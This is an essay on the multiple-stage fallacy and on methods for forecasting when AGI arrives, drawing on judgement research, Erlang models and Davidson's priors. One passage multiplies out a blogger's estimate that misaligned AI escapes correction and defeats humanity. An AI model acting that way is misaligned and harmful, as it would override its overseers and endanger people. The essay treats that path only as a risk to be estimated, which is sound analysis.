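In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that if a language model has a probability e of making a mistake on each token, the chance that n tokens are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, a 1,000-token answer would be right only 0.004% of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that the formula holds only if errors are independent, and cites evidence that error rates sometimes fall as a model works through a problem. When they do, the formula underestimates the chance of a correct answer.

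*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found the reverse on repetitive tasks with a single correct answer. The error rate per step rose with the length of the task, so multiplying per-step success rates measured on short tasks would overestimate success on long ones. For the same reason, *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) warns that a stage's average success rate on separate inputs may not hold when its inputs are the outputs of earlier stages.

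The steps in AI timelines have both positive and negative connections. Cheap computing lets researchers run more experiments, which makes better algorithms more likely. But getting close to transformative AGI could also make war more likely, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed. The 2023 post is probably right that forecasters more often neglect the positive connections, but they have to check the particular steps in each forecast.

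### Too many middling numbers

According to Yudkowsky, people also avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. This does little harm to one estimate and a lot to a long list. Suppose each of ten steps really has a 95% chance, given the steps before it. The chance of all ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

A forecaster who modestly says 80% each time gets

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%.

A sceptic who wants a lower answer only has to divide the steps more finely.

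When a forecast multiplies many stages, even a 99% probability for each one can be far too low. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, imagines someone estimating whether humanity will survive a century of superintelligent AI by taking the years one at a time. This person knows nothing about 2093 in particular and puts the chance of surviving it at 99%, then does the same for every other year. They have no reason to choose 99%, yet multiplying these estimates gives a 63% chance of catastrophe within the century.

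Harms was criticising an estimate by a blogger called Bentham's Bulldog, who put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster from misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers didn't intend) at 2.6%. Five things have to go wrong. People build superintelligent AI (90%), ordinary training fails to align it (30%), better methods fail as well (30%), nobody stops it after a near miss (40%), and it is capable of defeating humanity (80%):

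0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%.

The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy but denied committing it, because each of his estimates assumed that the earlier safeguards had failed. He added that people often make the opposite mistake and forget to multiply. Harms replied that a forecaster can say the estimates are conditional and still not adjust them enough.

The numbers give some support to Harms. Better methods get the same 70% chance of success as ordinary training, even though ordinary training has already failed by that point, which suggests that the problem is hard. They would have to be much better than ordinary training to justify that figure. Lowering their chance of success to 50%, and the chance of stopping the AI after a near miss from 60% to 40%, raises the total to 6.5%.

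None of this arithmetic proves that people really do avoid extreme probabilities. That is a question for laboratory studies of judgement.

### Missed routes and the mirror error

Yudkowsky didn't think alternative routes had played much part in Silver's mistake. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam were less sure, because they saw little justification for the assumption in Silver's calculation that failing any stage ends the campaign. Trump lost Iowa but stayed in the race and won New Hampshire.

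*Multiple stages of fallacy* argues that this problem is minor for a good list, because few routes to the outcome skip a step. For instance, it is hard to see how AI could take power from humanity without anyone having built and used it. Carlsmith treated his estimates as lower bounds because some catastrophes might not satisfy all six premises, but he doubted that they made up more than about half of the risk. Including them would therefore raise his estimate from 5% to at most about 10%, a small correction compared with the fifty-fold error in the ten-step example.

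The post's argument is much weaker when the main route is very unlikely. If the listed steps have a 0.4% chance of all happening, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated, one forgotten route with a 1% chance more than triples the total. Bentham's Bulldog gave an 8% chance to disasters in which people misuse AI, about three times his 2.6% for misaligned AI. The 2.6% may be a fair estimate of the risk from misaligned AI, but the total risk from AI also includes misuse.

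A forecaster who starts adding routes can make the mirror error. Suppose there are ten independent routes to an outcome and each has a 1% chance. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%.

If the forecaster is reluctant to go as low as 1% and says 10% for each, the answer becomes

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

People rarely write this calculation out. They more often call the case for an outcome "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several routes would be enough, and leave the listener to conclude that the outcome must be likely. The routes may also share a cause, and if they do, even accurate estimates give too high a total. For example, ten routes that each have a 1% chance, and that always succeed or fail together, have a combined chance of 1%.

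The same objection applies to adding three rescue events to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast at 5% each, since 5% is the sort of number people pick when they mean "unlikely".

### Kaufman's defence

Yudkowsky also criticized a blog post by Jeff Kaufman that estimated the chance of success for cryonics, which is freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. He called it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman, writing as jefftk (2016), replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had used conditional probabilities. For example, he had estimated the chance that the cryonics company would fail assuming that society had not collapsed first. He had also given a low probability to revival being too expensive, because a world that could revive people would probably have very cheap computers.

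Kaufman saw no alternative route worth adding. The main candidate was reviving the frozen body itself instead of scanning and simulating the brain, and he gave that less than a 0.1% chance because the preserving chemicals are so toxic. He wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had chosen the probability at which he would sign up, so he was not looking for a reason to say no.

He conceded that it is hard to imagine several surprising successes and fully absorb what they would mean. He also conceded that his first version included so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected.

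Kaufman defended the method in general by pointing to conversion funnels, which businesses use to predict how many people will buy something. Suppose 20% of a shop's website visitors put an item in the basket, half of those go to the checkout, and 60% of those pay. The shop can then expect 6% of visitors to buy. Kaufman said such estimates do pretty well, and much better than guessing the final percentage directly.

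Multiplication works well in this example, but the shop has an advantage that AI forecasters lack. It measures the 60% among people who have reached the checkout. If some visitors are keener to buy than others, they make up a larger share of the people at the checkout, and the 60% already reflects that. An AI forecaster can't observe many worlds in which the algorithms and cheap chips have already arrived, and so has to guess what usually happens next.

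### What holds, and how to check a forecast

Yudkowsky's advice not to multiply stages at all goes too far. Someone who guesses a single overall probability still has to allow for the same shared causes and missed routes, and leaves no working for others to correct. The advice also lets people dismiss any low estimate without finding the number that is wrong. One LessWrong commenter claimed that a tiny answer from six or more stages has at least a 90% chance of being a severe underestimate. The commenter used the same method to reach that figure, multiplying six guesses about the chance of not underestimating each stage. The calculation ignores the possibility that an overestimate at one stage cancels an underestimate at another.

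The most serious criticism is that forecasters update too little on the assumption that earlier steps succeeded, because this can make a forecast many times too low even when every estimate looks sensible. If forecasters prefer middling probabilities, that could cause an equally large error when there are many steps. Overlooking other routes to the outcome matters most when the multiplied probability is already tiny.

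A forecaster can look for these mistakes before publishing:

- Imagine that the first half of the steps have happened, and estimate the chance of the rest directly. If the answer is much higher than the product of the remaining estimates, those estimates are probably not conditional enough.
- Find the unknown that would change the most estimates at once. Estimate every step separately for each way it could turn out, multiply within each case, and take the average of the products, weighted by how likely each case is.
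- Merge the ten steps into three or four and estimate again, much as Carlsmith did when he restated his argument with fewer premises. A big change in the answer means that the number of steps was driving the result.
- Break down the opposite outcome as well. Someone who multiplies out a story of failure and gets 5%, then does the same for success and gets 10%, has 85% left to explain.
- For each step, ask how the milestone could happen without it, and add a probability for those routes. Ten routes at 10% each would mean expecting one of them to work on average, so anyone who finds that absurd should use lower numbers.

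## Does breaking a forecast into parts make people more accurate?

Yudkowsky's complaint is that people who multiply stages get probabilities that are too low. People who judge a chain of events without multiplying tend to make the opposite mistake. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel showed this with bets on coloured marbles in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973). One bet paid out if a single draw from a bag of half red and half white marbles was red, a 50% chance. Another paid out if seven draws in a row were red, from a bag with 90% red marbles, with each marble going back before the next draw. The chance of that is

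0.9⁷ ≈ 48%.

Most people preferred the seven draws. A third bet had a 52% chance of winning and needed at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag with only 10% red. Most people preferred the single draw to this bet. Bar-Hillel concluded that people judge a compound event by the chance of its parts, so seven 90% draws seem safe because each one does.

The true chances were only two percentage points apart, so these bets show the direction of the error but not its size. The probabilities were also known, so anyone who multiplied them would have got the right answer. Someone forecasting AI timelines also has to guess the probability of each step, and multiplying doesn't correct bad guesses.

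### Do people avoid extreme probabilities?

Yudkowsky also thought that people choose middling probabilities too often. The evidence on this is mixed. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes experiments in which people estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. Their estimates for botulism and heart disease were both too close to the middle. The typical estimate for botulism was 183 deaths, when the true figure was 2, and for heart disease it was about 24,000, when the true figure was 738,000.

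But when the same researchers asked people which of two causes of death was more common and how sure they were, people used extreme odds freely. They gave odds of exactly 100 to 1, or about 99%, more than a thousand times, and were right only 73% of the time. A 20-minute lecture on probability helped somewhat, but only 83% of the answers given afterward with odds of 50 to 1 or more were correct.

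If a forecaster gave each of ten steps a 99% chance, multiplying them would give a 90% chance that all ten succeed. If steps rated at 99% really succeeded 73% of the time, that chance would be 4%. The 73% figure comes from quiz questions and probably doesn't transfer to AI, but the example shows that a forecast made by multiplying probabilities can be far too high as well as too low.

### Listing the causes separately

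In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the support. Replacing a general description with a list of specific possibilities usually increases its support, because the list reminds people of things they had overlooked and draws attention to the rest. With made-up numbers, suppose "something derails AI progress" has a support of 2 and "nothing derails it" has a support of 3. The judged chance of derailment is 40%. If listing wars, pandemics and depressions raises the 2 to 4.5, the chance becomes 60%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about the world.

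Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory by describing a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors saw two possible diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. The other half saw the same list with three more diagnoses. They gave those three and "none of the above" a combined average of 69%, and gave gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, an average of 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

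Another experiment asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician judged only one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
| --- | --- |
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

A patient must either survive or die in hospital, so the two probabilities should add up to 100%. When medical students judged these chances for the same patient, the two averages added up to 99%. People seem to judge an event and its opposite fairly consistently, but to make mistakes when one side is split into several possibilities.

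In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast, five separate estimates combine to a 62% chance that at least one outside event derails progress. They would probably have given a lower number if asked only for the overall chance. We can't tell from the theory which number is more accurate. The separate judgements that totalled 164% must have been too high, but in the abdominal pain case the shorter list may have made doctors forget diagnoses they should have considered. The effect also isn't universal, since a list of untypical examples can make the whole category seem less likely.

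### Forgetting what is not on the list

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways something can fail, with a branch for each type of cause. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) describes an experiment in which people saw a tree for a car that won't start. It had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus "all other problems". People estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch. Other people saw a tree with three of the six branches missing, and should have counted the failures from those branches under "all other problems".

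| Group | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the short tree | What it should have been |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary people, first short tree | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Ordinary people, second short tree | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Car mechanics, first short tree | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, since on the same short tree the mechanics made about 41% of the necessary adjustment, compared with 16% for ordinary people. There were only 29 mechanics, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still adjusted too little.

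An AI forecaster is less likely to notice a missing branch than a mechanic working out why a car won't start, because mechanics have seen thousands of such cars and nobody has seen transformative AGI arrive.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more total weight when it was split into two. The same tendency would lower a forecast when its steps are divided more finely. For example, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 60% probability to inventing good robots and building them at scale. If they had treated inventing and building as separate steps, each would have needed about 77% to give the same result. A forecaster who thought 70% seemed about right for each would get 49%.

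### Estimating quantities from their parts

Researchers can more easily test whether breaking up a question improves accuracy when the answer is a number they can look up. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, gave ten such questions to 280 people. Some guessed each answer directly, while others estimated several parts and multiplied them. For example, someone might estimate how many pairs of men's trousers are made in a year from the number of men and how many pairs each buys.

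The table gives the average error as a ratio, so 10 means an estimate was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity | Direct guess | Estimate from parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat production in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the United States | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Sports shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
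| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The first six answers are all in the millions or billions, and breaking up the question helped with five of them. The last four are much smaller, and it reduced accuracy on three. MacGregor and Armstrong found the same pattern when they reanalysed two older studies. Breaking up the question helped with all nine problems that had huge, uncertain answers, and made no overall difference to the other six.

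The reported improvement of almost 20-fold on the six big numbers comes from subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing them gives a median improvement of about fourfold. The gains for shoes and trousers were small enough that they could be due to chance.

According to MacGregor and Armstrong, breaking up a question works when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole and their errors aren't all in the same direction. The immigration question met neither condition. People disagreed about each part as much as about the total, so they were replacing one hard guess with several. Multiplying two parts that are each 20% too high gives a result 44% too high, and multiplying ten gives about six times the true value. If the ten errors were independent and about that size, some would cancel, and the result would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.8.

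Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of the brain's computing power passes only one of these tests. The number is too large to picture, and breaking an estimate into parts helped most with numbers like that. One part, the number of synapses, is fairly well known, but the other, the computing needed for each synapse, is about as hard to judge as the total and accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty.

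These experiments also tested estimates of quantities, while most of the steps multiplied together in an AI forecast are probabilities. The probability of a one-off event can't be looked up in an almanac, so the success with car accidents only indirectly supports breaking up a question about AGI. It gives much better support for breaking up an estimate of how many chips the world will need.

### How long projects take

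The main finding about durations is the planning fallacy, the tendency to predict that one's own project will finish sooner than similar projects do. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students with nearly complete theses when they would hand them in. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, excluding four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted.

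The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. These predictions averaged 48.6 days, and only about half of the students finished by their own worst-case date. Their predictions were still informative, because students who predicted longer times generally did take longer.

The same thing happened with everyday tasks such as writing essays, cleaning a flat or fixing a bicycle. Students were 74% sure on average that they would finish their academic tasks on time, but finished 37% of them on time. Telling some of the students that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference. In another experiment, students said their thoughts aloud as they made a prediction. About 71% of the thoughts were about how the work would go, 7% about past projects, and 3% about what might go wrong.

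Justin Kruger and Matt Evans reported in 2004 that people gave longer and more realistic predictions of how long jobs such as holiday shopping, formatting a document and preparing food would take if they first listed the sub-tasks. The effect was larger for jobs with more parts. A forecaster who adds up the durations of steps should get a similar benefit, as long as the steps don't overlap.

Another remedy is to ignore the plan and look at how similar projects turned out. When Buehler and colleagues told students to connect their past experiences with their current prediction, the optimistic bias disappeared. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed this into reference-class forecasting, in which the forecaster chooses a set of similar past projects, finds how far each overran, and adjusts the new estimate to match.

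*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg et al., 2002) compared the planned and final costs of 258 transport projects. On average, railways cost 45% more than planned, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. Flyvbjerg's 2004 guidance for the British government used data like these to calculate how much to add to a project's planned cost. A railway planned at £1 billion needed a budget of £1.4 billion for an even chance of staying within it, and £1.57 billion for an 80% chance.

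These are cost overruns, so a forecaster can't use them directly to decide how many months to add. Flyvbjerg also suspected that many of the estimates were deliberately low to get the projects approved. The students had no such motive, so their results are better evidence of an honest mistake.

### Which mistake to expect

Bar-Hillel's subjects and the physicians in Tel Aviv erred in opposite directions because they made different kinds of judgments. Bar-Hillel's subjects judged the overall chance that at least one of several things would happen, and their estimates were too low because they stayed too close to the chance of a single draw. Each physician judged only one of a set of possibilities. When the researchers added those estimates together, the total was too high because each physician had given extra weight to the possibility singled out for them.

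A forecaster who estimates the probability of a long chain of events as a whole should therefore suspect that the estimate is too high, while one who divides the chain into many steps, each with its own reasons for failure, has more reason to worry that the result is too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are in the second group, because they estimated separate probabilities for five kinds of derailment but didn't estimate the chance of events that could speed AI up. A company's plan for building AGI is more likely to reflect the planning fallacy, because it describes a series of steps that all succeed.

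It is hard for forecasters to tell whether they have added a forgotten step or split an existing one in two, since both tend to lower the final estimate. It helps to ask whether the new step is a separate requirement, such as retraining AI systems on new algorithms, or just half of a step already in the forecast.

### From familiar tasks to new inventions

Students writing an essay have written essays before and know roughly what is involved, but researchers looking for a new algorithm often can't list the sub-tasks without already knowing the solution. Kruger and Evans's method is therefore of little use for the discovery steps in a forecast, though it should work reasonably well for building a chip factory.

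Reference classes have the same limit. Yudkowsky recommends them in *Planning Fallacy*, but only for projects that broadly resemble earlier ones. For an invention, the choice of class can determine the forecast. Nuclear fusion has been behind schedule for decades, while the Human Genome Project finished about two years early. AGI has some similarities to both projects but does not closely resemble either.

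The choice of past projects to compare against matters even for construction. *How Big Things Get Done* (Flyvbjerg and Gardner, 2023) gives an average cost overrun of 120% for nuclear power stations and 1% for solar farms, which consist of the same small unit repeated many times. A data centre is also made of repeated units, but the power station next to it may not be.

Another reason not to add a standard delay to every AI forecast is that the planning fallacy applies to people's predictions about their own projects. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when someone else would finish, the observers guessed too late. Many AI forecasters are predicting the work of companies they don't belong to, so they may also guess too late. An engineer's estimate for their own chip factory probably does need the added delay.

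## How can a forecast allow for steps nobody has listed?

A forecaster who can't list the missing steps can still give a probability to each possible number of them and work out how each number would change the forecast date. Adding a standard delay is cruder, because the right delay depends on how many steps are missing.

Suppose AGI needs k more insights, such as new learning algorithms, and researchers can't start looking for one until they have found the one before it. Insights arrive at random, at an average rate of r a year. The time until the last one follows what statisticians call an Erlang distribution, with a mean of k/r years and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of √k/r. The chance of finding all k within t years is

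P(all k by t) = 1 − e^(−rt) × (1 + rt + (rt)²/2! + … + (rt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!).

If researchers find one insight every two years on average, r is 0.5, and rt is 2.5 for a five-year deadline. With three insights missing, the chance is

1 − 0.082 × (1 + 2.5 + 3.125) ≈ 46%.

| Insights missing | Average wait | Standard deviation | Chance within five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 92% |
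| 3 | 6 years | 3.5 years | 46% |
| 10 | 20 years | 6.3 years | 0.03% |

The spread grows more slowly than the average because insights that come early partly offset those that come late. Someone who knew that exactly ten insights were missing could be 97% sure that AGI was more than a decade away, even without knowing what any of them were.

### When the number is unknown

Nobody knows the number for AGI. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the Oxford philosopher suggested that AI may have one more layer of capability to master, or ten. A forecaster who thinks one, three and ten missing insights are equally likely can average the three chances:

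(92% + 46% + 0.03%) ÷ 3 ≈ 46%.

This happens to match the answer for exactly three insights, but the mixture gives a much wider range. With three insights, there is an 80% chance that the wait is between 2 and 11 years. With the mixture, the 80% range is 8 months to 23 years.

The forecasts also move in opposite directions after a failure. Suppose five years pass without AGI, and nobody can tell which discoveries, if any, were among the missing insights. Someone who is sure that exactly three insights were missing at the start should become more optimistic, because researchers have probably found one or two of them by now. Their estimate of the chance of AGI in the next five years rises to 77%.

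For the forecaster with the mixture, five years without AGI is also evidence about how many insights are missing. That outcome had an 8% chance if one insight was missing, 54% if three were, and almost 100% if ten were. Dividing each chance by the sum of the three gives new weights of about 5%, 33% and 61%. The chance of success in the next five years falls to 32%.

A breakthrough can lower the chance of AGI arriving soon. If researchers find an insight tomorrow and AGI doesn't follow, then one insight wasn't enough, and either two or nine more are needed. The chance of AGI within five years drops from 46% to 36%.

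Uncertainty about the number of insights matters much more than uncertainty about any single insight. Suppose the forecaster is sure that there are three, but thinks one of them could take from one to four years on average. The chance of having all three within five years is then between 31% and 58%. Changing the number of insights from one to ten lowers the five-year chance from 92% to 0.03%. In the mixture, uncertainty about the number accounts for about three quarters of the variance in the date, while the random timing of any one insight accounts for about 5%.

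In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, the blogger TsviBT suggests starting with a mixture of Erlang distributions, each of which models the time needed to complete a given number of steps. TsviBT thinks that AI still lacks some important ideas, but has almost no idea how many. TsviBT gives a 3–10% chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years, another 40–45% over the following 45 or so, and a median of about 2075. These are intuitive guesses, since TsviBT didn't build the model, but the chance per year starts low and then rises, as it should if several things have to happen first.

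The rate of discovery is uncertain too. TsviBT would adjust the model for the number of people doing original AI research, but doubts that extra people help much when each insight depends on the last. AI that shortened the search for every insight would help far more. If insights came twice a year instead of once every two years, the chance of finding ten within five years would rise from 0.03% to 54%. Anyone who expects a large research speed-up therefore has less reason to expect a long delay from a long list of missing insights.

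### Steps in sequence and in parallel

All of this assumes that the insights have to come one after another. If ten teams can each start on a different insight today, AGI only has to wait for the slowest team. With all ten searching, the first success takes a tenth of two years on average, the next takes a ninth of two years, and so on:

2 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 5.9 years.

In sequence, the same ten insights take 20 years. The chance of having all ten within five years is

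0.9179¹⁰ ≈ 42%

in parallel, compared with 0.03% in sequence.

A forecaster who multiplies probabilities can easily confuse these two cases. Each insight has a 92% chance of arriving within five years of the start of its search, but in sequence the later searches start late. The chance of finding the first insight by the deadline is 92%, the chance of finding the second given the first is 78%, and the chance of finding the third given the first two is 64%. Early successes often make later steps more likely, as they did in Trump's campaign, but a shared deadline has the opposite effect. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for this when they worried that the algorithms for AGI might arrive too late to leave enough time for training.

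Working in parallel also requires enough people. If a fixed group of researchers divides its time among whichever problems remain, the average wait goes back to 20 years.

### Forecasts that list no steps

A forecaster can also ignore the steps and look only at how long people have been trying to build AGI. Laplace's rule, which gave Trump better odds after each win, works for failures too. If each year is a trial, then after n years without AGI, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/(n + 2).

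Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this to AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human for no more money. The field of AI is usually dated to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 failures. The chance of another 16, taking us to 2036, is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%.

That gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, which Davidson thought was too high. By the same rule, the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The answer also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year chance becomes 99%.

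Davidson's solution was to choose a more sensible chance of success for the first year. If this is 1/N, then after n failures the chance for the next year is

1/(N + n ÷ v),

where v controls how quickly the forecaster learns from failure. A small v means that the forecaster was unsure how hard AGI would be, so each failure lowers the chance more. For example, 100 failures reduce a chance of 1/100 to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1.

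To choose N, he looked at four reference classes:

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | How informative Davidson found it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly below 1/300 | Weakly |
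| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The conjectures have the best data but the least in common with AGI. The most relevant class contains 11 successful technologies, which took a median of 75 years, but it leaves out projects that never worked. Davidson tried to correct for this in his cautious estimate. He chose a central value of 1/300, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and said that a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more.

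With v equal to 1, a first-year chance of 1/300 means even odds that AGI takes no more than 299 years from 1956. The chance by 2036, given failure up to 2020, is

1 − 363/379 ≈ 4%.

A calendar year may be a poor measure of effort, so Davidson also counted each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial, and then each 1% increase in the computing used to develop the largest AI system. Both were growing fast, so more trials fell before 2036. The central estimates rose to 8% for researchers and 15% for computing. He combined the three versions, allowed a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and got 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave from 1% to 18% by 2036. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), the chance of AGI in the combined forecast reaches 10% in about 2044 and 50% after 2100.

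A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking* called the method useless, arguing that it makes no sense to talk about a "first trial" for AGI. Davidson answers this sort of objection by saying that the trials are a way to produce a distribution over how long AGI takes, which people can judge directly, so the trials don't have to be real. The claim that AGI has even odds of arriving within 299 years is meaningful, although it is still largely a guess.

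Davidson also tested models in which AGI needs several steps in sequence. At first they gave much lower probabilities than the simple version, but after a few decades the probabilities were within a factor of two of each other. The multi-step models didn't specify how many steps researchers had already completed by 2020, so only one might have remained.

The biggest weakness of this approach is that it ignores evidence of how close AI is to the milestone. In the calendar-year version, the annual chance fell from 1 in 364 in 2020 to about 1 in 370 in late 2026, because the method counts six years of rapid progress only as six more failures. Leaving out this evidence now makes the near-term estimates much too low, although Davidson thought in 2021 that it made them too high because AI was then nowhere near AGI.

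Davidson's point still holds that the failure to build AGI between 1956 and 2020 doesn't by itself make AGI unlikely soon, though many people think it does. People who expected AGI to take centuries should hardly have changed their minds after 64 years of failure, and if they expected it to take decades, the chance per year is still fairly high. In Davidson's framework, anyone who gave AGI less than about a 5% chance by 2036 must have thought from the start that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

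### Should unknown factors make a forecast longer or wider?

Three forecasters argued about unlisted obstacles in *AI Timelines* (2023), a written debate. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy gave a median forecast of 13 years until AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave 4 years, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch gave 40.

Cotra thought that Kokotajlo's forecast made little allowance for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take it into account. Kokotajlo guessed that the other two wanted to multiply his forecast by some factor, whereas he would add about three years. One of them agreed, and said adding a fixed number of years was a bad method without a strong reason specific to the field.

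Kokotajlo replied that Hofstadter's law is basically the planning fallacy, so it applies to forecasts made by imagining a series of steps but not to extrapolated trends. He argued that nobody looks at decades of steady improvement in computer chips and halves the future rate to allow for delays. He said he had already doubled the part of his forecast that came from imagining steps, since he could easily picture AGI in 2025 but gave 2027 as his median.

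This is a good argument about the trend itself, but a trend can reliably predict a milestone only if the forecaster has chosen the right threshold and left nothing out, which is what Erdil doubted. He gave a 50% chance that a computing-based model like Kokotajlo's included most of what mattered. If it did, he would roughly agree with Cotra; otherwise, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait. He thought forecasters could easily be missing something important, even though any particular thing they could name was unlikely to be it.

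Erdil's forecast is therefore a mixture, much like the one with one, three and ten insights. When half of the probability is on much later dates, the median falls near the latest dates in the other half. So he could take the faster model seriously and still have a median of 40 years, with a one in five chance of more than 175.

Cotra said that when the question is whether AGI will take more or less than four years, doubt about almost anything pushes the answer towards "more", because there is little room for it to push the other way. When someone asked why this wouldn't also apply to twenty years, she said that it might, but that there are many more examples of big changes to society over twenty years than over four.

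Greater uncertainty can lower or raise the chance of AGI by a given date, depending on the original forecast. Suppose a forecast has a median of two years and an 80% range of one to four years. On a standard skewed curve (a lognormal distribution), the chance of AGI within four years is 90%. If the forecaster becomes less sure and widens the range to between six months and eight years without changing the median, the chance falls to 74%. But for a forecast with a median of eight years and an 80% range of 4 to 16 years, widening the range to 2 to 32 years raises the same chance from 10% to 26%.

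One reader of the debate said that unknown factors should widen a forecast in both directions, because they can speed up progress as well as slow it down, and that many people mistakenly add only the obstacles. Another reader had worked on civil engineering projects and consumer products, where the surprises were mostly obstacles. The first answered that this was just the planning fallacy, a bias in how people forecast rather than a fact about the world.

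Unknown factors should mostly lengthen a forecast for a single project that needs everything to go right. A bridge can't open until every part is ready, so one late part delays it and an early one rarely helps. But when many groups are trying to invent a technology, the date depends on the fastest group. If five laboratories independently look for an insight that would take each of them two years on average, the first success comes after less than five months on average. For a competitive field with several possible routes, there is a better case for widening the forecast in both directions than for only lengthening it.

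Progress since the debate has been more consistent with small delays than with large ones. In the debate, Kokotajlo sketched a six-stage scenario that was slightly faster than his median forecast. In its fourth stage, AI agents were doing much of the work at AI companies by late 2025. He later judged, in a comment on *AI Timelines*, that AI had roughly reached this stage a few months late, although it still couldn't learn continually from experience. Another commenter doubted some of the details. The last stage, superintelligent AI by the autumn of 2026, didn't happen. Erdil, meanwhile, had cut his median from 40 years to 30.

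Kokotajlo's forecasts are also wider than his reputation suggests. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026) shows Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a median of 2030 and an 80% range from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI, which he defines more loosely, was 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. Both ranges extend much further after the median than before it, as they would in a forecast that mixed cases with few missing steps and cases with many.

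### When to add a safety margin

A team's plan for its own work is the clearest case for a margin. *Task estimation*, an essay on software development, describes a skilled team that expected to rewrite its product in six months and took two years. The team then began recording the estimated and actual time for each task.

The developers were very good at guessing the median, so about half of their tasks finished on time. But some of the others took so long that the average was 1.6 times the estimate, and trying to correct for this didn't help. The data are private, so outsiders can't check how well the pattern fits. If it is right, someone scheduling many tasks should multiply the estimates by 1.6, while someone who needs to be 99% sure of finishing a single task should multiply by about ten. The essay recommends such a big margin only when the risks are strongly one-sided.

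A margin like this should change the date someone plans for but not the forecast. If a forecaster adds three years for unknown obstacles and a government adds another five to be safe, nobody can tell what either of them believes. It is better for forecasters to publish the whole distribution and let each reader choose a date from it.

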